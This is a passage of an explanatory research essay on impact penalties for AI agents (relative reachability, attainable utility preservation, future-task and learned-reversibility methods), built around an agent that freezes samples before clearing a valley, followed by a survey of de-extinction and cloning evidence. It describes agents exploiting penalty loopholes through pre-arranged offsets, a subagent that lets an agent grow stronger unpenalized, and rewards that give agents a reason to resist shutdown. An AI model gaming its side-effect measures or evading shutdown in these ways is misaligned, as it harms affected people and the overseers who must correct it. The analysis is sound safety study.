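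Averaged over many random rewards, and ignoring the step or two needed to move between states, the scaled penalty for clearing without an archive is therefore (4/5 − 1/2)/(4/5), or about 0.38. It is about 0.17 with a useless archive, and about 0.04 if the agent expects to be able to reinstate the ecosystem in 50 steps. Random rewards therefore produce a penalty for the clearance, but a useless archive still reduces it, because some of the rewards happen to be high for "cleared, with an archive".

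With random auxiliary rewards, the AUP penalty is much smaller when the world is described in more detail. In the 2,048-state version of the valley, which lists ten stored samples separately, an agent that clears the land and keeps all ten samples can still reach 1,024 states. RR gives this a penalty of 1/2. But the highest of 1,024 random numbers is almost as high as the highest of 2,048, so the AUP penalty is only about 0.0005. A small penalty could be enough to keep the box out of the corner on Turner and colleagues' board, where the safe route was only slightly longer, but it won't protect the valley, because clearing the valley is the task.

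The SafeLife experiments used a different kind of auxiliary reward. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. From these steps, an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, learned to reduce each view of the board to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Across four tasks, the AUP agent's side effects were about 28 to 75 per cent of those of an agent trained the same way without a penalty. When a random projection of the image replaced the autoencoder, side effects fell by 48 per cent on one task but only slightly on the others.

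If a designer trained such a network on aerial pictures of the valley, its output would probably change when the forest disappeared. A useless archive in a freezer would not appear in the pictures, so it would earn no credit. Predicted regrowth would still earn credit, and a plantation that looked like the old forest from above might too.

Turner suggests giving the auxiliary rewards the same format as the task reward. On AXRP, Filan asked him whether side effects in a gas should be described by its temperature and pressure or by the position of every molecule, and he preferred this approach to either. An agent rewarded for clearing land would then have auxiliary rewards about land cover, which frozen cells can't satisfy. This would remove the credit for storing cells, but the agent's prediction about reinstatement would matter as much as before.

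In Overman and Bayati's score-based version for language-model agents, an archive would earn credit only if it changed how the evaluators scored the clearance.

### Why a laboratory can cost more than a freezer

Because AUP, unlike RR, also charges for gains in ability, real reinstatement capacity is expensive for the agent, while an archive costs almost nothing.

Before the agent makes an archive, the reward for stored sequences is worth 249, because the agent could make one on the next step. Making it now raises the total to 250, a gain of 1 point, and the scaled penalty with the two original rewards is 1/499, or about 0.002.

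Now add an auxiliary reward of 1 point for every step that ends with a working laboratory that can grow embryos, and suppose the laboratory takes 100 steps to build. At each step, building brings completion one step closer than doing nothing would. With k steps left, the gain is

250 · 0.996ᵏ⁻¹ − 250 · 0.996ᵏ = 0.996ᵏ⁻¹

The gain is about 0.67 for the first step and 1 for the last, and the 100 gains add up to about 83. Before scaling, the agent's penalty for the laboratory is therefore about 83 times its penalty for the archive.

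An agent whose task is to clear the valley can do better by not building the laboratory first. Suppose restoring the ecosystem takes 50 steps once the laboratory is finished. If the agent builds the laboratory before clearing, the penalty is 83 for building and 45 for clearing, or 128 in total. If it clears first, its model can still include a plan to build the laboratory afterwards and then restore the ecosystem, which takes 150 steps. The penalty is then about 113, with none for the laboratory. After scaling, the two penalties are close, at 0.18 for building first and 0.17 for clearing first, but clearing first also brings the task reward 100 steps sooner.

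This result depends on the set including a reward for laboratories. Without one, building a laboratory could go unpenalized. But equipment, staff and electricity are useful for many goals, so a varied set would probably lead to a larger penalty for a laboratory than for a freezer.

A designer could remove the disincentive by penalizing only losses, since Krakovna and colleagues treat that choice as separate from the rest of the penalty. But the penalty on gains that discourages the laboratory also gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown.

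### Turner's defence

Turner thinks it is desirable to penalize the power to rebuild ecosystems. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay in which he introduced AUP, first describes a bad impact as a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, then generalizes this to define impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. The essay says that impact "isn't quite about state reachability", so AUP was never meant to get exactly the same forest back.

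On this account, an action can have a high impact in two ways. It can use up resources or close off options, as when an agent turns the planet into paperclips and can then do little else. Or it can make the agent better at almost everything, as when it invents a powerful general-purpose algorithm. Making one paperclip does little of either. The essay also proves that an agent can't change its prospects for its own goal without changing them for at least one other goal. If the auxiliary set contained every computable goal, every useful action would therefore incur some penalty.

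This answers the objection that RR weakens as the agent's abilities grow, because AUP penalizes the growth itself. An agent that acquired the means to rebuild whole ecosystems would gain control over land, animals and biological production. That control would help with many goals, so the agent would face a penalty for gaining it before it cleared anything. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps the aim of building agents that have limited impact and don't seek power on their own.

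The essay also reports that AUP passes the Omni Test for an all-powerful agent. It passes because the essay's version of the penalty measures every impact against that of making one paperclip. For such an agent that reference impact is zero, and a special rule then penalizes every action except the no-op. Turner calls the result trivial and unrepresentative. With the scale that Turner and colleagues later used, the penalty would nearly vanish, because the same agent could restore anything in a single step and an action would therefore change each total by about 1 point in 250.

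Human disapproval is also part of the defence. A deactivated agent can't pursue any goal, so an action that makes shutdown more likely lowers all the agent's auxiliary totals. Suppose the agent expects to be able to restore the ecosystem, but clearing it carries a 20 per cent chance that people will switch the agent off for good. The penalty then rises from 0.09 to 0.27. If people reliably shut down agents that do damage, AUP agents would have a strong reason to avoid doing damage.

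But an archive could weaken this deterrent too, which would be another case of ex ante offsetting. If a well-publicized seed bank reassured people enough to lower the chance of shutdown to 5 per cent, the penalty would fall to 0.14, whether or not the seeds would ever grow.

### An archive that adds little power

Turner's argument is strongest when the agent gains a large new ability, but an archive doesn't have to give it one. Freezing some cells and storing some files hardly makes the agent better at anything, and the penalty in the example was 0.002.

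The penalty for making the archive is small even if the archive would work perfectly. While the forest stands, the reward for a living ecosystem is already worth its full 250 points, so an archive can't raise it. The archive affects this reward only once the forest is gone, when it reduces the loss from the clearance, so AUP never penalizes it as a gain. But if fire or disease might destroy the forest anyway, the archive raises the expected total a little, and AUP penalizes that increase.

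AUP also does not penalize abilities that the agent had from the start. If it already has a laboratory and the skill to use it, the baseline of doing nothing includes them too. The agent gains no power by clearing the valley, and its penalty is low because of power it acquired earlier or received from its designers. A false belief that it has such an ability also keeps the penalty low.

The essay's remedy for tactics like this is "intent verification". In its simplest form, it penalizes any action that doesn't make the agent's own task more attainable than doing nothing would. Freezing cells doesn't clear any land and delays the clearance by a step, so it would be penalized, which would stop the plan in the example. But the rule would fail if the archive helped with the task, for instance because a permit to clear the land required samples. A coarse action such as "survey and clear the valley"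 could also hide the sampling. The rule would penalize some sensible precautions too, such as copying a database before replacing it. The essay says the rule may be too strict, but considers that better than too lax.

On AXRP, Turner was less hopeful about ambitious uses of impact penalties than he had been. He thought the greatest loss from a very powerful agent would come from its taking power, not from "broken vases", and he leaned toward thinking there was no clean way to prevent this within a utility-maximizing framework. By that standard, destroying the valley's ecosystem is the broken-vase kind of damage, though on a much larger scale. If the agent has gained no power over people, they can still switch it off and give it a better goal, though only after the ecosystem is gone. Keeping that ability to correct the agent is much of what Turner wanted from AUP.

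### The agent's abilities and everyone else's

Turner defines impact informally by what people can achieve, but AUP measures what the agent can achieve. Filan said on AXRP that when a robot breaks a vase, the harm seems to be that the owner no longer has a vase, not that the robot doesn't. Turner replied that AUP uses the agent's abilities in large part for convenience, because designers know which actions a robot can take and it is hard to specify those of a human.

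He also said the substitution works if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do what they really want, because its abilities then limit how much they can lose. He acknowledged that the match is imperfect, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner, and agreed that AUP is more useful the more readily the agent accepts correction.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a gridworld in which the penalty depends on how quickly the agent could reach a red button. The agent builds a second robot that doesn't take its orders. When this robot stands next to the button, the penalty stays the same because the agent itself is no closer. Armstrong finds that such a helper lets an agent become stronger than the penalty was meant to allow, but not weaker. He considers this worse for AUP, which tries to limit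 the agent's power, than for RR, which tries to keep enough states within its reach.

In the valley, people might lose their timber, clean water and the chance to study the forest, and the surviving animals would lose their habitat. These losses affect the AUP penalty only if they change what the agent could do. If only the agent can read its files and thaw its cells, the clearance still scores 0.09, even though nobody else could restore any part of the valley.

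## Do discounting, better baselines and other refinements close the loophole?

None of the proposed refinements closes the loophole, though several make it smaller. Discounting raises the penalty when reinstatement is slow, inaction rollouts raise it when the agent expects its archive to decay, and weights on states can remove the credit for a useless archive. But an agent that wrongly predicts quick and reliable reinstatement still gets a low penalty under all three. Reversibility estimates learned from experience depend less on such predictions, but an agent might have to clear the valley to get that experience.

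### Discounting

When Filan asked about repaired vases on AXRP, Krakovna answered that discounting still penalizes the time a repair takes. The same answer applies to the four-state valley. Let each step last a year, and suppose that an agent with an archive is certain to have the ecosystem back after N years. Each of the two intact states is then γᵣ^N times as reachable as it was from the untouched valley, and the discounted RR penalty is

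RR(3; 1) = (1 + γᵣ)(1 − γᵣ^N)/4

With N at 50, this comes to about 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.024 at 0.999. If there is no way back, it is about 0.50 at either discount factor. An agent that earns 1 point per year of cleared land will clear the valley unless β is above about 5 at a discount factor of 0.99, or about 41 at 0.999. If there is no way back, the threshold is about 2.

Discounting also repairs a fault in the undiscounted formula, which gives full credit for any method that has some chance of working and that the agent can repeat for ever. If each attempt takes a year and succeeds with probability p, the discounted reachability of the ecosystem is

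γᵣp / (1 − γᵣ(1 − p))

At a discount factor of 0.99, a method that works one time in a million has a reachability of about 0.0001, so the penalty stays at nearly 0.50. A method that works 1 per cent of the time has a reachability of about 0.50, which lowers the penalty to 0.25.

However, these results depend on how long a step lasts, and the formula doesn't fix that.

| Length of a step | Steps in 50 years | Penalty at 0.99 per step |
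|---|---|---|
| One day | About 18,000 | 0.50 |
| One month | 600 | 0.50 |
| One year | 50 | 0.20 |
| Ten years | 5 | 0.02 |

With a discount of 0.99 per day, a forest 50 years away has a reachability of about 10⁻⁸⁰, which is effectively zero. That would protect the valley, but it also penalizes harmless changes that take a while to reverse. If the agent mows a meadow that grows back within a year, the reachability of the unmown meadow drops to 0.026, and the penalty is almost as large as if the meadow were gone for good.

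A designer could choose a discount factor of 0.9 per year, which gives the meadow a reachability of 0.9 and the forest 0.005. But recovery time doesn't reliably indicate harm. Suppose foresters cut down a wood that reliably regrows from its stumps in 20 years, while an agent wrongly predicts that it can rebuild a rainforest from frozen cells in five. At 0.9 per year, the wood has a reachability of 0.12 and the rainforest 0.59, so cutting down the wood gets the larger penalty even though it is harmless.

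### The stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. In the valley, making the archive incurs no penalty under undiscounted RR, because it removes no options. Clearing is then compared with an intact valley that already has an archive. The penalty is 1/2 if the archive is useless and 0 if reinstatement counts as certain. These are the same values as under the ordinary inaction baseline, but the agent is penalized once instead of at every step. If cleared land earns 1 point per step and the agent discounts its rewards at 0.996, clearing is worth 250 points in total, so β must exceed 500 to protect the valley from an agent with a useless archive. The designer could set β that high, but this doesn't help if reinstatement counts as certain, because the penalty is then zero for any β.

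The stepwise baseline also removes the agent's reason to look after the archive. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a formal version of the open-door example, in which the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the agent's penalty.

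A freezer that needs regular refills of liquid nitrogen works like the door. After the clearance, the samples will thaw if the agent does nothing, so the agent is not penalized for letting them thaw. With the ordinary inaction baseline, losing the samples would still raise the agent's penalty to 3/4.

Inaction rollouts are meant to catch delayed effects like this when the agent acts. Krakovna and colleagues replace the reachability of each state x with an average over a future in which the agent does nothing more:

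RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · R(sₖ; x)

Here sₖ is the state after k steps of inaction, starting from s. Suppose the agent believes that its archive would certainly work, but that the samples will be useless after m years without attention. For the first m years of the rollout, it could still reach all four states from the cleared valley. After that it could reach only one. From the uncleared valley it could reach all four throughout, so the penalty for clearing is

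3γᵐ/4

With yearly steps and γ at 0.99, this is 0.68 if the freezer would fail after 10 years and 0.27 if it would fail after 100. It is zero if the agent predicts that the samples will last forever. Rollouts therefore account for an archive's decay only if the world model predicts it. If the model leaves out power cuts, the agent gets full credit for a freezer that would fail in one.

Turner and colleagues use a simpler version that compares the two futures at a single later step, so it misses anything that happens afterward. If the comparison is nine years ahead and the freezer fails in the tenth year, the archive looks permanent.

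*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a different problem with rollouts. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the rollout assumes that it does nothing after take-off. The paper suggests developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current one. This makes sense for jumping, but in the valley, if the current policy includes refilling the freezer, the rollout contains no decay and the penalty for clearing returns to zero.

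Even in the rollout with inaction, R(sₖ; x) measures what the agent could reach if it started acting again after k steps. An archive that would survive a century of neglect therefore gets full credit throughout, although an agent that stayed switched off would never use it.

### Preparing the offset in advance

Turner once listed properties that a good impact measure should have, though he no longer endorses grading measures this way. One of them, "no offsetting", is that the measure should not give the agent a reason to make the world artificially more like it was, or would have been. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt is ex post offsetting, because it comes after the rescue. In ex ante offsetting, the agent first builds a device that, at the press of a button, both rescues the vase and puts it back.

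Turner thought that allowing ex ante offsetting in general would bring back the harms of ex post offsetting, since the agent would only need to arrange the offset in advance. But he was unsure where to draw the line. Someone who builds a self-driving car to take Bob to work also starts a chain of later events, and it seems too restrictive to penalize each of the car's movements separately from the plan.

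An archive is ex ante offsetting in the broad sense, but it doesn't fit the button example, because the button puts the vase back, while the archived samples stay in the freezer. A machine that automatically replanted the valley would fit the example. A ban on devices like the button would therefore forbid the machine, which might bring something back to life, and allow the archive.

Offsetting can also be desirable. Krakovna and colleagues argue in their paper on future tasks that this depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it afterwards. Likewise, if an agent clears a valley only to reach the ore underneath, it should restore the valley. Discounted RR with the ordinary inaction baseline gives it a reason to, since the penalty continues every year until the ecosystem is back. But the agent would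 not learn whether its archive works until it tried to use it.

If the task is to have cleared land, restoring the valley undoes the task. Krakovna and colleagues would handle such cases with a task reward that gives the agent reward in every state where the task remains done. The reward of 1 point per step of cleared land does this, and it already keeps the agent from ever using its archive. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore side effects, and that such a reward gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

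Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to identify which effects follow from the goal, and preventing the agent from offsetting those effects but no others. That might separate good restoration from bad, but it wouldn't affect the archive, because the agent makes it before the goal has had any consequences. On AXRP, Krakovna mentioned the option of resetting the baseline once the agent completes its task, which she called "hacky". In the valley, the cleared land would then become the baseline, so the missing forest would no longer add to the penalty.

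Participants in an online exchange about impact measures discussed a larger version of the problem, in which an AI turns the Earth into diamond mines and then cleans up. One worried that calling this low-impact would allow practically anything, as long as the AI cleaned up afterward. Another replied that the AI shouldn't carry out such a plan without consulting people in detail, but that if it had already turned the Earth into mines, it should clean up, and a measure that discouraged this would be flawed. The first answered that a low-impact AI would dig a few mines with little disruption and leave no mess to clean up.

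The two participants disagreed about what the AI should do once the damage exists, but neither thought that a planned clean-up made the damage acceptable. An agent with an archive gets credit on just that basis when it clears the valley, before anyone has restored anything. A third participant pointed out that "clean-up" needs defining. People would want the AI to restore the nitrogen in the atmosphere but not to erase their memories of the AI, and distinguishing between the two brings human values back into the definition.

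### Switching the agent off halfway

Another property on Turner's list is "shutdown-safe", which means the measure penalizes any plan that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. His example of such a plan is juggling bombs, which is harmless only as long as the juggler keeps going.

A plan to archive, clear and restore the valley is unsafe in this sense. In the example with yearly steps, if the agent is switched off at any time in the 50 years after the clearance, the valley is left bare or half-restored, and perhaps nobody else can use the freezer. Undiscounted RR leaves out this risk because it is calculated as if the agent can keep acting for as long as it needs.

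Discounting could represent the risk that the agent stops running. The future-tasks paper treats the discount factor as the probability that the agent's run continues for another step. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that people switch the agent off for good, it has a 36 per cent chance of still running after 50 years, and the penalty for clearing is 0.31. This interpretation gives the designer a reason to prefer one discount factor over another. It also removes the dependence on step length, because a yearly risk of 2 per cent converts into a smaller risk per day. The designer could also apply the factor only to recoveries that need the agent, so the agent would not be penalized when a meadow takes a year to regrow by itself.

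This would be an improvement, though nobody seems to have tested it. The agent would still get 36 per cent of the credit for a restoration plan that may not work at all.

### Hypothetical future tasks

In the future-tasks method, the designer assumes that the agent will finish its current task and then receive a new one at random, which is to reach some state i. The agent gets an extra reward for being in a good position to do so:

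r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to reach state i from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

By itself, this reward would make the agent take the sushi away from the diner, because some future tasks need sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent, which starts from the state that inaction would have produced and attempts the same future task. Whichever agent finishes first waits for the other, so N becomes the larger of their two step counts. The real agent gains nothing from keeping a task possible if the reference agent couldn't do it.

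In a deterministic world, the method is equivalent to RR with the ordinary inaction baseline, so the archive earns the same credit. In the valley, with yearly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the average of Vᵢ is 0.990 if the agent does nothing and 0.794 if it clears the land but could reinstate the ecosystem in 50 years. The difference is 0.20, as before.

The paper also introduces a new rule that sets β to the highest value that still lets the agent complete its current task. This doesn't require a hidden measure of good behaviour, and it works well when a robot can reach its goal by several routes. But when the task is to clear a valley, the rule always selects a β too low to prevent the clearance. At most, the penalty will make the agent prefer to freeze some cells first.

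*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses this order, so that the agent first applies a constraint protecting those affected and then uses its own objective to choose among the remaining options. Overman and Bayati instead adjust the penalty weight while the agent runs, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. A low violation rate is reassuring for actions the agent repeats many times, but less so for an action it takes only once, such as clearing a particular valley.

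In the gridworld tests, the exact version of the future-tasks method caused no side effects and didn't interfere with the sushi. It ran out of memory on the largest board, which had three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation ran there and averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. The network has to estimate distances between states that the agent has never travelled between, so it could overestimate how easily the agent could restore an earlier state from an archive.

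The future tasks also belong to the agent rather than to the people around it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another (2025)* describes an assistant that leaves every state reachable while a bystander loses the ability to bring some of them about. Reachability measures would show no change. The paper measures the bystander's empowerment, or how much their actions influence future states over some period. Over ten years, the valley's neighbours would lose options that depend on a living forest, even if the agent kept a backup in its freezer. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalizing a drop in empowerment can miss cases where people lose some options and gain others. If the cleared land offered the neighbours enough new uses, their empowerment might not fall.

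### Weights and costs

One of two additions to RR that Krakovna and colleagues suggested is to weight each state by how much people value being able to reach it, using weights learned from human feedback. If all the weight in the valley goes to the two states with a living ecosystem, the undiscounted penalty for clearing is 1 whether there is a useless archive or none, so storing useless samples no longer earns credit. But if the agent predicts that reinstatement is certain, the penalty is still zero without discounting, or 0.39 with a 50-year wait and a yearly discount factor of 0.99.

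Leaving the weights out is also risky. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant with a penalty on the total mass of its waste. The AI might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Weights would fix this, but the designer would have to find out what people value and express it correctly.

The other addition is the term for lost reward. The agent would lose its points for cleared land if it restored the forest, so the forest would count as less reachable and the penalty for clearing would rise. This most directly addresses the problem of an agent that could restore the valley but never would.

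It works only for costs that are included in the task reward. Suppose the agent receives a single payment for the valley's timber. Restoring the forest afterwards would take a laboratory, staff and decades of work, but none of this would reduce the agent's reward.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents (2026)*, which treats agents' actions as risks to be priced, uses fixed limits instead. An action has a side effect if it changes certain parts of the world and the agent alone cannot freely and immediately reverse the change within time and cost limits set by contract. A 50-year restoration would exceed any reasonable time limit, with or without an archive. But the definition covers only what the contract lists, such as financial ledgers, databases and legal commitments, so it would cover the valley only if someone thought to list it.

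### Learning what is reversible

An agent can estimate reversibility from experience instead of trusting a predicted restoration. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) simultaneously trains a robot to do a task and to undo it. A "reset policy" practises returning to the starting conditions and learns how likely it is to succeed from each situation. If the estimate for a proposed action is below a threshold, the reset policy blocks the action and takes over. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of times a human had to reset the environment by 78 per cent.

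The estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so Eysenbach and colleagues train several estimators and look at how much they disagree. In the most cautious setting, one low estimate is enough to block an action. This helps against an agent that searches for a restoration plan its model overrates. If five estimators each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a plan, all five would approve it only once in 100,000 cases. But they learn from the same experience, so if that experience doesn't show how frozen cells fail, they may all make the same mistake.

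The method also has to recover from its own errors. After the reset policy has failed a set number of times, the method declares the state irreversible and a human resets the environment. This works when a robot's task only requires someone to pick up a fallen object, but if a valley has lost its forest by the time the state is declared irreversible, no human can reset it.

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to tell which of two observations came first, which avoids the need to practise resets. For example, people see glasses break but never see fragments turn into glasses, so the order is easy to guess and the change is probably irreversible. The researchers prove that a transition with a low score on their measure is hard to reverse for an agent following the same policy, but a high score doesn't prove that a transition is easy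 to reverse.

One of their tests resembles land management. An agent can reach its goal along a stone path or across grass, which it spoils by stepping on it. With a filter that rejected actions below a reversibility threshold, the agent learned the task without spoiling any grass. However, the filter had been trained on the recorded steps of a randomly moving agent, which had presumably spoiled a lot of grass.

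In the valley example, this approach would give an archive little credit at first, because records of land use contain many forests followed by bare ground and few old forests that grew from frozen cells. But the comparison covers only a limited window of time, so slow natural regrowth could look irreversible too. *Learning to Undo* lists this window among four weaknesses of the method. Another is that the network can learn one agent's habits instead of facts about the world. If nobody ever tries to replant a valley, for example, replanting looks impossible.

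Learning to Undo replaces the network with a count of actual returns. After each action, the agent has K steps to return to its previous state. A return counts as 1 and a missed deadline as 0, and the reversibility estimate is a running average of these results. An archive alone would never count as a return. But a first clearance has no earlier results to average, so its penalty depends on the starting estimate the designer chooses. An estimate of 0 gives the full penalty, and 1 gives none. If K steps took 50 years, the first correction to that estimate would come 50 years after the clearance.

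The same paper's algorithm can also undo a bad step by returning the agent to its previous state. In one test, this cut falls from a cliff by more than 99.8 per cent. Software can restore an earlier state in a simulation, but not after a real forest has been felled.

More recent tests show how these methods fail when recovery is physically impossible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) uses simulated tasks with traps of adjustable severity. Agents using the methods of Leave no Trace and Learning to Undo got stuck more often as the traps became harder to escape. None got permanently stuck on matching tasks where the traps looked the same but were escapable.

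They also identify a weakness in judging reversibility from the order of events. When an object has fallen out of a robot's reach and lies still, one moment looks like the next, so a network that detects the direction of time can't distinguish this from harmless rest. Frozen samples have the same problem, because a viable cell and a dead one can both sit unchanged in a freezer for years.

Detection worked better than recovery in the experiments. With a robot arm and a sliding cube, a learned detector predicted falls very accurately, but at the hardest setting about 95 per cent of runs still ended with the cube out of reach because the arm couldn't get in front of it. An agent in a valley is better placed, since it can decide not to clear the land. But the benchmark gets its true answers by saving a state in a simulator, trying ways to recover, and then restoring the state exactly, which nobody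 can do with a real valley to test whether it will grow back.

Language-model agents that book flights or change customer records raise the same issue. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a human curator records which actions can undo which others, and how completely. Before the agent acts, the system looks for a sequence of undoing steps, and blocks the action if it finds none or if the sequence scores below 0.80. Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis, "not proof that recovery will succeed". Average task reward rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task area, and reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm.

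Under such a system, an archive would earn credit only if the curator had written that it can restore an ecosystem. This helps guard against an agent's optimism, but the scoring rule is poorly suited to long restorations because it gives a sequence the score of its weakest step. If a restoration needs ten steps and each scores 0.9, the sequence scores 0.9 and passes, but if those scores were independent probabilities of success, it would work only about 35 per cent of the time.

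## What can be brought back from stored genomes, cells and seeds?

People have used stored seeds to replace a large crop collection and stored cells to clone a small number of healthy animals. But nobody appears to have used them to re-establish a wild, self-sustaining population of an extinct animal, let alone an ecosystem. On present evidence, an archive of a valley's wildlife is much closer to the useless archive in the four-state example than to the one that is certain to work.

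Reinstatement depends on at least seven things, listed here roughly from the easiest to store to the hardest.

| Requirement | Purpose | Does an archive hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence data | Records the order of the letters in an organism's DNA | Yes |
| Viable cells or seeds | Supply living material for a new organism | Yes, if they survive storage |
| An egg and a surrogate mother | Turn an animal's cell into an embryo and carry it to birth | Usually not |
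| A varied group of founders | Lets a population breed without severe inbreeding | Only with samples from many individuals of both sexes |
| Learned behaviour and microbes | Help the young to find food, digest it and avoid danger | No behaviour, perhaps some microbes |
| Habitat | Provides soil, water, a suitable climate and space | No |
| Other species | Provide food, pollination, shelter and much else | Only as samples, with the same requirements |

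An agent can store the first two cheaply, while the clearance destroys much of the rest.

Real archives follow the same pattern. In June 2026 the US Fish and Wildlife Service signed an agreement with Colossal Biosciences, a Dallas company that edits the genes of living animals to resemble extinct ones. *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the partners intend to collect material from over 2,300 threatened and endangered species. They would freeze DNA, tissue and reproductive cells, and publish a digital genome for each species. Colossal also plans to turn some samples into pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body. Its chief executive compared the plan to Noah's Ark, although the archive would store samples rather than live animals. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation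 of Imperiled Species* (2026) describes the stored material as support for research and population management, and the agreement commits no federal money.

### From a sequence to an animal

A genome sequence is a text file, and nobody can yet grow an animal from it alone. The usual plan is to take a living cell from a species related to the extinct one, edit its DNA to match the extinct species' DNA at chosen places, and clone an animal from the edited cell. This requires an accurate sequence and the ability to make enough edits.

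Part of an extinct species' genome may be unrecoverable, as with the Christmas Island rat, which died out around 1900. Old DNA survives only in short fragments. A program matches each fragment to its position in a living relative's genome, but it can't place fragments where the two species differ too much. *Probing the genomic limits of de-extinction in the Christmas Island rat* (2022) used the high-quality genome of the brown rat as the guide, but nearly 5 per cent of the sequence was still unrecoverable. Twenty-six genes were completely absent, and another 1,661 were less than 90 per cent complete. Genes for smell and immunity were disproportionately affected, so an edited rat might differ from the original in how it finds food and resists disease.

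More sequencing doesn't fill these gaps. In *Mapping the Genomic Limits of De-Extinction*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) also tried a slightly better match, the black rat, as a guide, and 3.44 per cent of its genome remained uncovered. When they simulated much deeper sequencing, with each letter read 110 times on average, coverage levelled off at about 96 per cent. Simulated fresh DNA did no better than simulated old DNA, because the obstacle was the difference between the species.

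An agent that samples a valley before clearing it is in a better position, because it has undamaged DNA from living animals and can assemble long stretches without a related species' genome as a guide. The missing 5 per cent is therefore a problem mainly for species that are already extinct, and only a weak objection to an archive made in advance.

Writing the sequence back into a cell is the bigger problem. Lin and colleagues counted about 59 million single-letter differences between the Christmas Island rat and the black rat, plus 5 million places where one genome has letters that the other lacks. They consider it unrealistic to expect gene editing to reproduce an extinct genome exactly.

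Colossal's best-known animals have far fewer changes. The three grey wolves it presented in 2025 as dire wolves carry 20 edits in 14 genes, according to *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species*, which dates the split between the two lineages to 5.7 million years ago. The edits reproduce a few chosen traits, in coat and body size, but leave out most of the dire wolf's genome. To make the animals, Colossal put edited wolf nuclei into dog eggs and used large dogs as surrogates. *Engineered proxies and the illusion of de-extinction* reports two live births from 45 embryos.

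Kluger (2026), in *The Woolly Mammoth's Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected*, reports that Colossal set a 2027 target for a mammoth pregnancy when it announced the project in 2021, and now expects a mammoth sometime in the 2030s. An agent that relied on the 2027 target would have overestimated the discounted reachability of mammoths.

### From a cell to an animal

A frozen cell already contains a genome, so a laboratory doesn't have to synthesise one. To clone an animal, the laboratory removes the nucleus from an egg, inserts a body cell from the donor, lets the embryo develop for a few days and transfers it to a surrogate mother. Novak, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, found 56 species and subspecies in which cloning has led to at least one live birth or hatching. Most embryos fail, with published success rates averaging no more than about 3 per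 cent and ranging from below 1 to 18 per cent in conservation projects.

The first attempt to bring back an extinct animal by cloning involved the bucardo, or Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat. In 1999, researchers froze skin cells from the last living bucardo, a female that died in 2000. According to *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies* (2009), they combined these cells with eggs from domestic goats and used Spanish ibex or ibex–goat hybrids as surrogates. They made 439 embryos and transferred 208 to 57 surrogates. Seven became pregnant, and one carried a kid to term. The kid died within minutes of lung defects. *De-Extinction* dates the birth to 2003.

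Cloning has worked better for the black-footed ferret, a North American predator that people thought was extinct until some were found in Wyoming in 1981. Before the cloning, every living black-footed ferret descended from seven animals. The Frozen Zoo in San Diego had kept tissue from an eighth, a female called Willa that died in 1988 and left no living descendants. Laboratories produced one healthy clone of Willa in 2020 and two more in 2023. In 2024 one clone, Antonia, gave birth to three kits, two of which survived (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Advancements for Black-footed Ferret Conservation Continue with New Offspring from Cloned Ferret* (2024) describes them as the first black-footed ferrets born to a clone.

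Four more litters followed in the summer of 2025, with twelve kits in all, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins*. Two of the three original clones have died, but Willa's genes are now in a second generation of descendants. This is the best evidence so far that a cell can be useful after more than 30 years in a freezer. But the evidence only covers adding one animal's genes to a living population, because the ferrets already had a captive breeding programme, keepers and mates.

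Przewalski's horse is a similar case. *Endangered Przewalski’s Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* (Novak, Ryder and colleagues, 2025) describes two clones of a stallion whose cells the Frozen Zoo stored in 1980. The team put one embryo into each of 11 domestic mares. Seven became pregnant, and two gave birth to healthy foals, one each from the 2020 and 2023 attempts. The stallion was valuable because breeders had neglected him, and only 61 of the 8,316 horses born in the breeding programme between 1978 and 2023 descended from him.

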